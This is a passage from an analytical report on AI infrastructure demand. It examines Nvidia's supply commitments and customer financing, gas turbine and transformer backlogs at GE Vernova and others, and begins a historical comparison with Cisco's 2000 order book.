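The October 2025 figure is from Boardroom Alpha's copy of Nvidia's results commentary, and the January figure is from Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2026 Results*. The later figures are from Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for April, the July report, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026). Dividing each figure by that quarter's cost of revenue, which is mostly the cost of making the products sold, shows how far ahead Nvidia has bought.

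| End of | Supply commitments | Cost of revenue in the quarter | Quarters covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | $50.3 billion | $15.2 billion | 3.3 |
| January 2026 | $95.2 billion | $17.0 billion | 5.6 |
| April 2026 | $119 billion | $20.5 billion | 5.8 |
| July 2026 | $279 billion | $24.1 billion | 11.6 |
| October 2026 | $390 billion | $29.2 billion | 13.4 |

Nvidia's commitments grew almost eightfold in a year while its quarterly costs roughly doubled, so most of the increase came from buying further ahead. At each quarter's rate of spending, the commitments covered about four times as long as they had a year earlier. Nvidia expects its costs to keep rising, so the commitments will last less than the three years and four months implied by the last row.

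The change in the balance understates new orders, because Nvidia also receives goods during the quarter:

new commitments = rise in commitments + goods received

Nvidia's purchase commitments rose by $160 billion from April to July. Its cost of revenue was $24 billion and its inventory grew by $6 billion, so it received roughly $30 billion of goods. New commitments were therefore about $190 billion, more than six times deliveries. For a supplier, this would be a book-to-bill ratio above six, with each quarter's new orders equal to about a year and a half of sales at the current rate.

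### How much of the rise was memory

In April, Nvidia attributed its commitments to producing at larger scale and ordering further ahead. In July it described them as "primarily memory and manufacturing facilities". The new wording suggests that memory contracts made up much of the increase, but Nvidia does not give separate figures for the two.

By a rough estimate, HBM alone would make up 22 to 41% of Nvidia's cost of supplying Rubin systems. In its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, Nvidia expected about 1.5 million of its processors to fill 4.25 GW of data centers, or about 350,000 per gigawatt. At TrendForce's prices for 2027, the HBM in each Rubin accelerator costs $6,900 to $12,700, so a gigawatt needs $2.4 to $4.5 billion of it. Nvidia expects revenue of about $40 billion per gigawatt of Rubin, and supplying that gigawatt would cost it about $11 billion. Memory's share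 of the purchase commitments may be higher, because these systems also use ordinary DRAM and Nvidia commits to buying memory years ahead.

The effect of higher memory prices on the total is

price effect = total commitments × memory's share × (1 − old price ÷ new price)

Suppose the memory in the July total cost twice as much as it would have under April's contracts. The result depends heavily on memory's share:

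| Memory's share of the July total | Price effect | Total at the old price | Increase since April at the old price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | $42 billion | $237 billion | 99% |
| 50% | $70 billion | $209 billion | 76% |
| 70% | $98 billion | $181 billion | 52% |

If memory prices doubled, price would account for between a quarter and three fifths of the $160 billion rise. Even with the highest memory share, Nvidia ordered much more in July than in April after adjusting for price. The doubling is an assumption, but a plausible one, since chief financial officer Colette Kress told investors in August that memory prices had risen more than Nvidia expected and would go "even higher into next year".

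### When the payments fall due

| Fiscal year | Approximate dates | Due to suppliers, as of July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rest of 2027 | August 2026 – January 2027 | $92 billion |
| 2028 | February 2027 – January 2028 | $87 billion |
| 2029 | February 2028 – January 2029 | $88 billion |
| 2030 | February 2029 – January 2030 | $6 billion |
| 2031 and later | From February 2030 | $6 billion |

This was still the latest schedule at the start of December 2026. Nvidia had announced the $390 billion total for October, but its quarterly report was late. Kress told a conference on December 1 that the report was nearly complete.

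In April, $95 billion was due in the rest of fiscal 2027 and $24 billion after that. By July, the amount due after fiscal 2027 had grown to $187 billion, and that growth accounted for the whole net increase in commitments.

The fall from $88 billion to $6 billion reflects when most contracts end and does not mean that Nvidia expects demand to collapse. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that Kress described supply agreements extending through the end of the decade. But only 4% of the July total was due after January 2029, so the total provides very little evidence of how much computing Nvidia expects to sell in 2030.

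### How much of next year Nvidia has already bought

The schedule becomes more useful when set against Nvidia's sales forecast. Revenue in the first three quarters of fiscal 2027 was $81.6 billion, $96.2 billion and, according to Nvidia's November results, $115.8 billion. The company forecast $130 billion for the fourth, which would bring the year to about $424 billion. It expects revenue to grow by about 75% in fiscal 2028, with a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products) of 72 to 73%. That gives

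revenue: $424 billion × 1.75 ≈ $741 billion

cost: $741 billion × 27.5% ≈ $204 billion

share already bought: $87 billion ÷ $204 billion ≈ 43%

Total commitments have grown by $111 billion since July, so the true share of the implied cost is probably higher. If Nvidia paid off $30 billion of its fiscal 2027 commitments between July and October, and the amounts due later are split between years as before, about $150 billion would be due in fiscal 2028, or three quarters of the implied cost. The delayed quarterly report will give the actual amount.

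Some of the money due in a year pays for products that Nvidia will sell later. For the second half of fiscal 2027, for example, Nvidia owed suppliers $92 billion, but its results and forecasts imply a cost of revenue of only about $66 billion. The difference may go into inventory, deposits or production facilities. If payments in fiscal 2028 exceed the cost of revenue by the same proportion, the 43% falls to 31%, and the 75% to 54%.

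Even the lower figures are large for a year that had not begun. The commitments make it more credible that the company will produce enough to meet its revenue forecast, and Kress cited them as a reason for confidence in the forecast. They can't show that customers will want the products at the planned price.

### Customers' forecasts and Nvidia's own

In August, Kress said customers' forecasts "point to our growth doubling next year", but Nvidia expected to grow by about 70% because supply was limited. Revenue was already growing by nearly 100%, so doubling that growth would literally mean about 200%. Analysts on the call took it to mean growth of 100%, and chief executive Jensen Huang did not correct them, though he said growth without supply limits would be "a lot higher".

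On the analysts' reading, Nvidia could supply about 85% of what customers forecast (1.7 ÷ 2.0). If customers expected to receive only that share and padded their forecasts by 18% to compensate, padding would explain the entire gap. The real shortage could also be larger than the gap if customers had already reduced their plans to what they thought Nvidia could deliver. The forecasts alone don't show whether either happened, and customers can revise them more easily than firm orders.

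Nvidia's own forecast is better evidence because suppliers' capacity limits it and the company has paid for part of that capacity. Still, Nvidia gains from publicizing the unmet demand, because suppliers are more likely to expand if they believe the shortage is real. Huang said on the same call that he needed the whole supply chain's help to deliver more.

In November, Nvidia raised the growth forecast by five percentage points, to about 75%. The higher rate also applies to a larger fiscal 2027 base, so the increase in dollars is larger than the five-point change suggests. Price increases that take effect early in fiscal 2028 account for some of the growth. Nvidia expected to sell more than it had forecast in August, but that is not by itself a sign that customers wanted more, because supply was limiting sales.

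### Revenue per gigawatt

Nvidia also publishes estimates of how much it can earn from each gigawatt of data center capacity:

| Hardware generation | Nvidia's potential revenue per gigawatt |
| --- | --- |
| General-purpose computing, before AI | $3–5 billion |
| Hopper | $18 billion |
| Grace Blackwell | $25 billion |
| Vera Rubin | $40 billion |

Huang put the total cost of a gigawatt data center at about $60 billion, up from $30 billion about five years earlier. Nvidia's share has grown partly because it sells more of the equipment inside. The Rubin figure includes server processors, several kinds of networking equipment and a separate chip for fast responses from AI models, made with technology from Groq. If a customer buys Nvidia's processors instead of Intel's, Nvidia's revenue rises even if the number of data centers doesn't.

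These figures make it possible to convert sales into power. Data centers provide about 93% of Nvidia's revenue, or roughly $393 billion in fiscal 2027 and $688 billion in fiscal 2028 on its forecasts. If everything it sold in fiscal 2027 were Blackwell and everything in fiscal 2028 were Rubin, then

fiscal 2027: $393 billion ÷ $25 billion ≈ 15.7 GW

fiscal 2028: $688 billion ÷ $40 billion ≈ 17.2 GW

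Revenue would grow by 75%, but the power needed to run the hardware would grow by only about 10%. The real increase is uncertain, because both years contain a mix of generations and many customers won't buy Nvidia's full range. Computing capacity should grow much faster than power, since Rubin does more work per watt. Nvidia claims 30 times Blackwell Ultra's throughput per megawatt, presumably on workloads that suit the new chips. Forecasting turbine orders from revenue growth would therefore overestimate them, and measuring computing capacity in gigawatts would miss most of its growth.

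### What happens if demand fails

Nvidia's supply commitments are only partly firm orders. The company lets suppliers buy materials according to criteria it sets, and "in certain instances" it can cancel, reschedule or adjust the agreements before placing a firm order, though changes may cost it money. Nvidia does not disclose how much it could cancel, or at what price, so the $390 billion total is closer to an upper limit on what it would owe than to an estimate. Some of its memory suppliers' contracts have take-or-pay clauses or deposits, which would make the memory portion harder to cancel.

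Nvidia has $279 billion of supply commitments, but its customers have made far smaller long-term commitments to it. In July, it reported only $3.2 billion of revenue still to come from contracts longer than a year, much of it for software and support. It also held $2.8 billion in advance payments from customers. The $3.2 billion excludes shorter contracts, which probably cover most orders for the next few quarters, and predates a deal, announced in August, for Amazon to install another 2 million Nvidia processors by the middle of 2028. Even so, for deliveries in 2028, Nvidia was relying mostly on its customers' forecasts while making much stronger promises to its suppliers.

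A line in Nvidia's accounts, "excess inventory purchase obligations", gives the amount the company expects to lose on goods it has ordered but won't need. It was $2.7 billion in January, $3.1 billion in April and $2.1 billion in July. As a share of supply commitments, it fell from 2.9% to 0.8% between January and July. Nvidia's accountants evidently thought the company had ordered little that it wouldn't need. But the line is a poor early warning, because it grows only once the company recognizes that it has ordered too much.

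Purchase commitments can quickly turn into losses. Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China to comply with earlier US export limits. In April 2025 the US government restricted its sale too, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter, equal to about 10% of revenue. It recovered only $180 million of this in the next quarter. Across all products, Nvidia's charges for surplus goods in the April quarter were $2.3 billion for inventory and $3.0 billion for purchase obligations, so more than half of the cost was for goods that had not yet arrived.

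The H20 was unusual because a single government decision removed the market for a specialized product while demand for Nvidia's other chips was strong. Memory and wafer capacity are easier to use for something else. In a general slump, though, other buyers would have a surplus too, and Nvidia took inventory losses in the 2018 and 2022 downturns. A loss of 10% on $390 billion would be $39 billion, about half of Nvidia's operating income in the October quarter. Nvidia could easily absorb that at its current profits, but those profits would also fall in a slump.

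### Financing the customers

Nvidia also uses its own money and credit to help customers buy its hardware. Its July report and August call describe several kinds of support:

| Support | Amount | Nvidia's risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investments in leading AI labs | Nearly $50 billion so far | The shares lose value |
| Guarantee of OpenAI's leases at a site in Ohio | Up to $105 billion | OpenAI defaults on rent or power payments |
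| Agreements to rent capacity from AI cloud companies | $36 billion | Nobody else rents the capacity |
| Data center leases that Nvidia plans to pass on | $20 billion | Nobody takes them over |
| Guarantees of AI cloud companies' leases | $3.5 billion | The companies default |

The chip company has also given some customers with good credit ratings between 90 days and a year to pay. It is arranging credit support for nearly 2 GW of computing for a second AI lab. Six investment firms, including BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, plan to raise more than $500 billion from other investors for the labs' data centers.

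The agreements with neoclouds guarantee them a minimum income. A lender usually wants a long-term tenant before it finances a data center, but a neocloud may prefer to rent to many smaller customers. Nvidia therefore promises to pay for part of the capacity if nobody else does. The neocloud borrows against that promise and buys Nvidia's hardware. In return, Nvidia gets a share of the rental revenue above the guaranteed minimum.

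The Ohio guarantee covers leases for 4.25 GW. It takes effect in nine stages as the buildings open, starting in fiscal 2029, and ends early if OpenAI gets a satisfactory credit rating. The site may use only Nvidia's AI hardware, with limited exceptions.

Critics call such arrangements circular financing, because the supplier's money comes back to it as sales. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in an AI lab, which spends it all on Nvidia hardware that costs $2.75 billion to make. Nvidia records $10 billion of revenue and holds shares in the lab, for a net outlay of $2.75 billion. If the lab fails, Nvidia loses only that outlay, while an outside investor who put in $10 billion loses all of it. Nvidia can therefore afford to support a customer that other investors would consider too risky.

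This reasoning is weaker during a shortage. If another customer would have paid $10 billion for the same hardware, Nvidia gives up $10 billion by supplying the lab, and it has little reason to pay for extra demand. Nvidia forecasts a shortage through at least the end of fiscal 2028, but the Ohio guarantee starts after that, so it may help secure sales for a time when hardware is no longer scarce. The guarantee also protects Nvidia against competitors, since OpenAI and Anthropic are both designing their own chips.

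Kress acknowledged in August that "some will call this circular financing". She replied that the labs have proven technology and fast-growing customer numbers, but lack the credit history to finance data centers themselves. She said Nvidia's risk was limited because other customers could use the same hardware. On the neocloud agreements, she said that Nvidia makes no loans and that independent lenders assess every deal.

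The argument about reusing hardware is convincing if one lab fails while demand for computing remains strong. Reuse would offer much less protection if demand fell everywhere, because Nvidia would have to honor its guarantees while trying to sell the parts it had ordered. The lenders' approval is also less independent than it sounds, because they take Nvidia's guarantee into account when assessing each deal.

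Nvidia expects the labs it supports in this way to account for about a quarter of its business in fiscal 2028, or roughly $185 billion of its forecast revenue. The remaining $556 billion would still be well above total revenue in fiscal 2027, so supplier financing can't explain most of the forecast. But some of the remaining customers may be cloud companies buying hardware to rent to the same labs, so more than a quarter of the revenue could depend on the labs' success.

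When Nvidia funds a customer's purchase or guarantees its debt, the customer risks less of its own money, and the order partly reflects Nvidia's expectations rather than the customer's. Nvidia's supply commitments already reflect those expectations, so an analyst who treats the order as independent confirmation counts them twice.

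## Reading backlogs for gas turbines and power transformers

Almost all of Nvidia's supply commitments end by January 2029, while GE Vernova is already taking turbine reservations for 2031. Order books for power equipment therefore extend further into the future than any others in the AI supply chain. They are also the hardest to interpret as a signal of AI demand, because power companies, oil producers and governments buy the same machines for reasons unrelated to AI.

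### Why a data center needs them

A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and uses the hot exhaust to spin a generator. Many plants also use the leftover heat to make steam, which drives a second turbine. A data center owner that can't get enough grid power can buy its own turbines. More often, a power company buys them and sells the electricity, in which case the data center doesn't appear in the turbine maker's accounts.

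A generator step-up transformer raises the voltage at the power plant to reduce energy losses over long distances. Large power transformers lower it again near the data center, and distribution transformers lower it further for use inside buildings. A one-gigawatt data center would need five large transformers of 200 megawatts each, not counting spares, and about 400 distribution transformers of 2.5 megawatts each.

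### The parts that take longest to make

The parts of a gas turbine that take the longest to make are the blades and vanes closest to the flame. The gas around them is hotter than the melting point of their metal, so each has narrow internal channels that carry cooling air. A foundry makes a wax model of the blade around a ceramic core, coats it in more ceramic, melts out the wax and pours in a nickel alloy. For the hottest blades, it cools the metal slowly so the whole part forms a single crystal. Workers then dissolve the core, drill cooling holes and add a heat-resistant coating. Few foundries can do this reliably, and they also supply jet engine makers, so a turbine maker that adds assembly lines can still be short of blades.

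The core of a large transformer is made of thin sheets of grain-oriented electrical steel, whose aligned crystals carry a magnetic field with little loss. Only one company makes this steel in the United States. Skilled workers wind insulated copper around the core, largely by hand, then dry the assembly in an oven and fill its tank with oil. The manufacturer tests the transformer at voltages well above normal and may have to take it apart if it fails. Few test halls are large enough for the biggest transformers.

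Smaller parts can also delay a transformer. In October 2026, GE Vernova agreed to a $9 billion deal to buy Trench Group, which makes bushings, the insulated connectors that carry current through a transformer's tank (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova in $9B deal to buy high-voltage manufacturer*).

### GE Vernova's 122 gigawatts

GE Vernova publishes the most detailed turbine figures. The June and September 2025 figures come from *GE Vernova Inc ($GEV) Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), and the December figures come from a March 2026 investor conference transcript by GE Vernova (2026).

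| End of | Firm orders | Slot reservations | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2025 | 29 GW | 25 GW | 55 GW |
| September 2025 | 33 GW | 29 GW | 62 GW |
| December 2025 | 40 GW | 43 GW | 83 GW |

The total rose to 100 GW in March 2026, 116 GW in June and 122 GW in September, and GE Vernova (2026) expects at least 130 GW by the end of the year. News reports often call this total the backlog. The 116 GW "backlog" in the headline of Martucci's July article, for example, includes reservations.

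The totals can also be used to check whether customers are dropping out:

contracts leaving the book = total at the start + new contracts − total at the end

For the last quarter of 2025, opening backlog plus new contracts minus closing backlog gives 62 + 24 − 83 = 3 GW. GE Vernova shipped 3 GW that quarter, so customers cancelled almost nothing. For 2026, ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026) reports 52 GW of new contracts in the first nine months, and the same formula gives 83 + 52 − 122 = 13 GW. This is a little over 4 GW a quarter, which is consistent with the company raising its quarterly output toward 5 GW. Even if it shipped only 3 GW a quarter, customers cancelled no more than about 4 GW of contracts over the nine months.

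New contracts slowed sharply in the third quarter. If 4.3 GW left the book each quarter, customers signed for about 21 GW in the first quarter, 20 GW in the second and 10 GW in the third. Martucci reports that chief executive Scott Strazik told investors that both orders and reservations had slowed. Meeting the year-end target would take 13 GW of new contracts in the fourth quarter (8 GW of growth plus 5 GW to replace deliveries), which is still well below the first two quarters.

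In the same quarter, the value of GE Vernova's orders nearly doubled from a year earlier to $29 billion, led by power equipment. This is probably because a reservation counts as an order only once it becomes firm, which Strazik said takes six to 18 months. Many of the firm orders from the summer of 2026 would then reflect decisions customers made in 2025. New contracts in gigawatts are an earlier sign of changing expectations, because orders in dollars can keep rising for a year after customers lose interest.

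The slowdown could have several causes. Some customers may expect to need less power. Others may have found the price too high, or wanted a turbine in 2028 and had no use for one delivered in 2031.

### How a reservation becomes an order

A customer who reserves a slot still has to arrange the rest of the project, including a site, permits, fuel and a way to sell the power. Strazik said uncertainty about fuel is one reason GE Vernova may not yet count a reservation as an order, even when it holds "a substantial amount of cash" from the customer.

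The conversion rate in late 2025 fits his estimate of six to 18 months. Customers began the fourth quarter with 29 GW of reservations and turned 8 GW of them into orders. At that pace, converting all 29 GW would take about 11 months.

A customer that cancels loses its place in the queue and, depending on the contract, some or all of its deposit. It would also pay more to order again. ServerNews reports that GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt in 2026 to be nearly 50% higher than in 2025. A customer that reserved a gigawatt of turbines for $800 million in 2025 might have to pay nearly $1.2 billion for the same equipment in 2026.

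Rising prices discourage customers from cancelling, but they also make it less risky to reserve too many turbines, because a customer may be able to resell a surplus slot bought at last year's price if the contract allows a transfer. The low number of cancellations so far is therefore weak evidence that customers need every turbine they have reserved. As with memory contracts, a fall in prices would be a harder test of whether deposits deter cancellations.

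Another reason to reserve more turbines than needed is that waiting for power is expensive. Nvidia's chief executive put the cost of a one-gigawatt data center at $60 billion, of which about $40 billion could go to Nvidia. Suppose the owner can delay buying Nvidia's hardware but has already spent the other $20 billion. At 8% annual interest, a one-year wait for power would cost $1.6 billion. A 10% deposit on $1.2 billion of turbines is $120 million, so a spare reservation would be worthwhile if it had more than a 7.5% chance of preventing a year's delay. The deposit and interest rate are assumptions, but even a 30% deposit would be worthwhile for an owner who put the chance at 25%.

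### What a kilowatt costs

The most quoted price for gas power is $2,500 per kilowatt, an analyst's estimate for US orders in late 2025. Utility Dive reported that Strazik called it "a practical illustration of where the market is today" but disputed that prices had peaked.

The $2,500 per kilowatt presumably covers a finished power plant, including construction, because it is too high to be GE Vernova's price for a turbine alone. In September 2025 the company's equipment backlog was $54 billion, including more than $26 billion of electrical equipment. That left less than $28 billion for 33 GW of firm gas turbine orders, or under $850 per kilowatt, even if the remainder contained no wind turbines or other machines. Dividing a turbine backlog in dollars by $2,500 per kilowatt would therefore give less than half the true capacity.

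The average price also depends on which kinds of turbine are ordered. In the third quarter of 2025, orders leaned towards small and aircraft-derived turbines, which cost more per kilowatt, according to StatementDog's *GE Vernova Inc (GEV) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. If these make up a larger share of the 2026 orders, the 50% increase overstates the price rise for any given turbine.

Price increases give evidence of demand that the backlog in gigawatts doesn't. Reservations at the end of 2025 cost on average 10 to 20% more than the turbines GE Vernova already had on order. Customers were paying more for later delivery, which is hard to explain if they reserved slots only because reserving was cheap.

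### Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries

The German manufacturer Siemens Energy had a gas turbine backlog of nearly 70 GW when Penrod reported on it earlier in 2026. *Siemens Energy Revenue Jumps 15.5%* (Kizhakedath, 2026) gives the company's total backlog as €164 billion for the fiscal year that ended in September. Orders were 1.5 times revenue, and the backlog equaled 3.7 years of revenue.

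These totals are too broad to measure gas turbine demand. Siemens Energy's total also includes wind turbines, grid equipment, and maintenance contracts that can run for many years. GE Vernova's $197 billion backlog in September 2026 included $93 billion for services, much of it on machines that customers installed long ago.

Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, the third large maker, said in 2025 that it would double its turbine capacity over about two years, after first planning a much smaller increase. ServerNews mentions spring 2026 reports that the company was modernizing production to meet demand from AI data centers.

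Customers ordered 38 GW of gas turbines in three months, 71% more than a year earlier, according to *Rekordquartal!: Gasturbinen-Boom bei Siemens Energy* (2026), a German news report from August. Siemens Energy ranked first. GE Vernova signed contracts for about 20 GW in the second quarter, but many of these were probably reservations, which a count of orders would leave out. The ranking of turbine makers can therefore depend on whether reservations are included.

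Demand has also spread to smaller makers. South Korea's Doosan Enerbility has overtaken Siemens Energy in the number of US gas turbine orders, according to a ServerNews headline. Its customers may be new buyers or buyers who gave up waiting for another maker, and some may still have a reservation with one of the three large makers.

### Why makers have expanded slowly

In October 2025, with 62 GW under contract, GE Vernova CEO Scott Strazik saw no reason to expand turbine production beyond the planned 20 GW a year. Turbine makers remember the boom around 2000, which ended with empty factories. A factory that opens in 2029 needs decades of orders to repay its cost, but the current order book covers only its first few years.

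GE Vernova raised output mainly inside its existing plants. By October 2025, it had installed almost 200 new machines and hired about 800 production workers that year. Expanding existing plants costs less than building a factory and leaves less equipment idle if demand falls, so the company needed little confidence about demand in the 2030s to make its first increases in output.

Turbine makers also profit from scarcity. Strazik said in March 2026 that higher reservation prices explained an expected increase of at least $8 billion in the profit margin in the year's equipment backlog. Expanding faster would let a maker sell more turbines, but at lower prices, so slow expansion doesn't prove that a maker distrusts its customers.

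GE Vernova has since become more willing to expand. In September 2026, Strazik said the company was accelerating its capacity additions by 50% that year, according to Insider Monkey's *GE Vernova (GEV) Has a $176 Billion Backlog*. The 50% applies to the additions, not to total output, so if the planned addition was the 4 GW a year that Strazik had outlined in December 2025, the increase would be 2 GW. That is small compared with the growth of the order book, which had almost doubled in a year, but it reverses what Strazik said the previous October. At 24 GW a year, the 122 GW under contract would take about five years to build.

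### Ways around the queue

A data center owner that can't wait for a large turbine can use aircraft-derived turbines, piston engines or fuel cells instead. Aircraft-derived turbines are jet engines adapted to drive a generator. They usually produce 30 to 60 megawatts each and arrive nearly complete. Crusoe, which builds AI data centers, ordered 29 of them from GE Vernova, with a combined output of almost 1 gigawatt. Gas-fueled piston engines are smaller still, and an owner can install them in rows. Fuel cells produce electricity from gas by a chemical reaction instead of burning it. In 2024 the utility American Electric Power agreed to buy up to 1 gigawatt of fuel cells from Bloom Energy for data centers.

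These machines generally cost more per kilowatt or use more fuel than a large, efficient gas plant. Companies that buy them are paying to get power sooner, so these orders are a better sign of urgent demand for computing than a reservation for 2031. The buyers are also easier to identify, because utilities have less reason to pay extra for speed.

The same project can appear in several order books. For example, a one-gigawatt site might open in 2027 on aircraft-derived turbines, switch to large turbines in 2030 and keep the small ones as backup. Its owner would have ordered 2 GW of generation for 1 GW of computing. If the owner also installed 20% more large turbines than the site needs, so that it could run during repairs, the total would be 2.2 GW. The owner wants all of these turbines, so none of the orders is a duplicate, but adding up the makers' backlogs would still overstate the size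 of the site by more than a factor of two.

Owners may also double-order, for example by holding reservations at both GE Vernova and Siemens Energy. GE Vernova has had few dropped contracts, but this is weak evidence against double-ordering, because a customer with two reservations has little reason to give one up until the other turbine is nearly ready. For slots in 2029, that could be two years away. Turbine makers don't publish customer lists that would let an outsider match reservations by site, but announced projects, air permits and utilities' regulatory filings can identify some customers.

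### Transformer waits and prices

The wait for a transformer depends on its type. The figures for the two larger types are Wood Mackenzie averages that Global Data Center Hub cites, and the figure for distribution transformers is from the US government's National Renewable Energy Laboratory.

| Type | Main buyers | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distribution | Utilities, builders, data centers | Up to 2 years (2024) |
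| Large power | Utilities, factories, data centers | 128 weeks on average |
| Generator step-up | Owners of power plants | 144 weeks on average |

Prices rose along with lead times. Wood Mackenzie estimated in 2024 that transformers cost 60 to 80% more than in January 2020. A year later, it estimated that large power transformers cost 77% more than in 2019. Steel, copper and labor also became more expensive over the period, so part of the rise would have happened without a shortage.

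Transformer waits lengthened too early for AI to be the main cause. Wood Mackenzie put the average at about 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024. The later average for large power transformers is 128 weeks, so nearly all of the increase came by early 2024, before most of the growth in AI spending. This comparison is rough because the earlier averages cover several types of transformer, but it fits the laboratory's finding that waits for distribution transformers had grown fourfold since before 2022. ChatGPT came out in November of that year.

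Other causes explain the timing better. The laboratory estimates that more than half of US distribution transformers are over 33 years old, and utilities have to replace them as they fail. Every new solar or wind farm needs transformers to connect to the grid, and electric cars and heat pumps add load in neighborhoods. Manufacturers had spent years in a slow market with little reason to train coil winders or expand, and electrical steel was scarce.

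Wood Mackenzie estimated that US demand for generator step-up transformers almost quadrupled between 2019 and 2025, while demand for large power transformers slightly more than doubled. A data center needs a generator step-up transformer only if it has its own power plant. Some of the new power plants using these transformers will serve data centers, but solar and wind farms accounted for much of the growth.

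### A transformer maker's own figures

Prolec GE, which came under GE Vernova's full ownership in early 2026, sells almost all of its transformers to US customers. In mid-2025 it had an equipment backlog of about $4 billion and expected $3 billion of revenue that year. Dividing the backlog by the revenue gives a wait of 69 weeks, about half of Wood Mackenzie's 128-week average for large units. At that rate of revenue, a 128-week wait would require a backlog of about $7.4 billion.

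Part of the difference comes from smaller transformers, which Prolec can make faster. Another part comes from frame agreements, in which a regular customer agrees on general terms and places specific orders later. Prolec leaves these agreements out of its backlog, so a utility may effectively have a place in the queue that doesn't appear in any published figure. A transformer backlog can therefore understate demand, while a turbine total that includes reservations overstates it.

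In October 2025, Prolec forecast modest revenue growth of about 10% a year, which would take it past $4 billion in 2028. It expected this growth to come from higher prices as well as volume. It had also spent about $300 million on expanding its factories and saw no clear shortage of capacity, according to StatementDog's summary. By comparison, GE Vernova's turbine contracts almost doubled in the year to September 2026. Prolec's forecast shows little sign that its customers had told it to expect an AI boom that would transform the grid by 2028.

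The takeover also inflated GE Vernova's backlog growth. The backlog grew by $13 billion in the first quarter of 2026, but $5 billion of that, more than a third, was Prolec's existing backlog (GE Vernova, 2026).

### How to isolate AI's share

The simplest method is to add up orders from customers whose business is known. GE Vernova received about $600 million of orders for electrical equipment from hyperscalers in 2024 and $900 million in the first nine months of 2025. Its backlog of electrical equipment grew from $6 billion at the start of 2023 to more than $26 billion in September 2025. Even if none of the hyperscalers' equipment had shipped, their known orders would account for only

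($0.6 billion + $0.9 billion) ÷ $20 billion = 7.5%

of the increase. Hyperscalers' orders in 2023 would raise the share, as would those from smaller data center companies, but most of the growth clearly came from elsewhere.

Part of the rise in electrical orders came from synchronous condensers, which data centers rarely buy. These are large spinning machines that keep a grid stable, especially one with a lot of solar and wind power. GE Vernova booked $1.6 billion of them in Saudi Arabia in the third quarter of 2025, four times its hyperscaler orders for electrical equipment in that quarter. The Saudi orders reached $2.5 billion for the whole year, according to GE Vernova (2026). An analyst who attributed the rise in electrical orders to AI would have counted these Saudi grid orders as demand for computing.

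Data centers became much more important in 2026. A profile of Strazik published with the earnings call transcript puts data center orders at more than $5 billion in the first half of the year. Total orders were $18.3 billion in the first quarter. In the second, the backlog grew by about $13 billion and revenue was $11.1 billion, which implies orders of roughly $24 billion. Data centers therefore accounted for

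$5 billion ÷ ($18.3 billion + $24 billion) ≈ 12%

of the company's orders. The estimate for the second quarter could be off by $4 billion either way, which would put the share between 11 and 13%. If the $5 billion covers only electrical equipment, as the earlier hyperscaler figures did, data centers' share of all orders is higher because they also buy turbines.

Direct orders are only a lower limit, because utilities also buy equipment to supply data centers. AI's full share is

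AI share = d + (1 − d) × u

where d is the share that data center companies buy themselves and u is the part of everyone else's purchases that will supply data centers. This treats all data centers as AI, which overstates AI's share somewhat.

For turbines, ServerNews reports that GE Vernova has about 100 buyers in 25 countries and that 20% of them are data center operators. If these operators buy as much as the average customer, d is 20%. The result for the 122 GW under contract then depends mostly on u:

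| Other buyers' turbines that will supply data centers (u) | AI's share | Gigawatts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 28% | 34 |
| 30% | 44% | 54 |
| 50% | 60% | 73 |

The value of d is also uncertain. If each data center operator bought twice as much as each of the other customers, d would be 33%. Particle News, an automated news service, similarly reported that hyperscalers held about a third of paid reservations in October 2025. With d at 33% and u at 30%, AI's share would be 53%, or 65 GW.

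The location of orders can narrow the range for u. In the third quarter of 2025, GE Vernova sold its largest turbines to customers in Mexico, Kuwait, Poland and Malaysia as well as the United States. Most electricity from a new plant in Kuwait will probably go to homes and industry, while a plant in Virginia or Texas may depend on demand from data centers. Grid connection requests and power contracts are separate evidence of how much electricity data centers expect to use. A utility's regulatory filing is often the best source, because the utility has to explain why it needs the plant and may name the customer.

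### How far each series is a signal about AI

Turbine contracts are worth following even though the estimated range for AI's share is wide, because few other records extend to 2031. The change in new contracts is more informative than the total. If GE Vernova's other customers sign for a steady amount each quarter, a drop in new contracts from 20 GW to 10 GW must come mostly from data centers and the utilities that serve them. Splitting new contracts by type of customer would test that assumption and be more useful to outsiders than a new total.

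Strazik estimates that reservations take at most 18 months to become firm orders, so nearly all of the 43 GW reserved at the end of 2025 should be on firm order by the middle of 2027. If customers keep extending their reservations instead, they probably reserved turbines for projects without a site, fuel or financing. Even a firm turbine order is evidence of expected demand for electricity rather than for computing. A utility can sell the power to someone else if a data center never opens, so it risks less on AI than a company that orders chips.

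Transformer lead times are a poor signal of AI demand. They had more than doubled before most of the AI spending began, and they would stay long without that spending because utilities are replacing old equipment. They are useful mainly for judging whether a planned data center can open on time. Data center companies' orders for electrical equipment are much better evidence of demand. At GE Vernova, these orders rose from $600 million in all of 2024 to several billion dollars in half of 2026. But this equipment usually arrives within about three years, so even these orders are weak evidence of how much computing the buyers expect to need after 2029.

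## How earlier order books turned out

Earlier shortages can test these records because their orders have had time to be delivered or canceled. The ten cases below run from internet equipment in 2000 to Nvidia's H100 chip in 2023. They include order books that collapsed within months and others that customers honored almost in full.

### Cisco, 2000–2001

Cisco was the leading maker of the routers and switches that direct internet traffic. Memory and optical parts ran short early in 2000, and by October the company had a $3.8 billion backlog, according to strategy+business' *Why Cisco Fell*. Late that year, it told customers that delivery would take 26 weeks, according to eWeek's *Cisco Limping From Sudden Shortfall* (2001).

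The $3.8 billion backlog looks too small for a 26-week wait. Cisco sold $6.5 billion of products and services in the quarter to October 2000, so the backlog equaled less than eight weeks of sales. The long wait probably applied to only some products, but the definition of backlog also mattered. Cisco (2001) counted only orders due to ship within 120 days, a limit it later cut to 90, so an order with a 26-week wait entered the backlog two or three months after the customer placed it.

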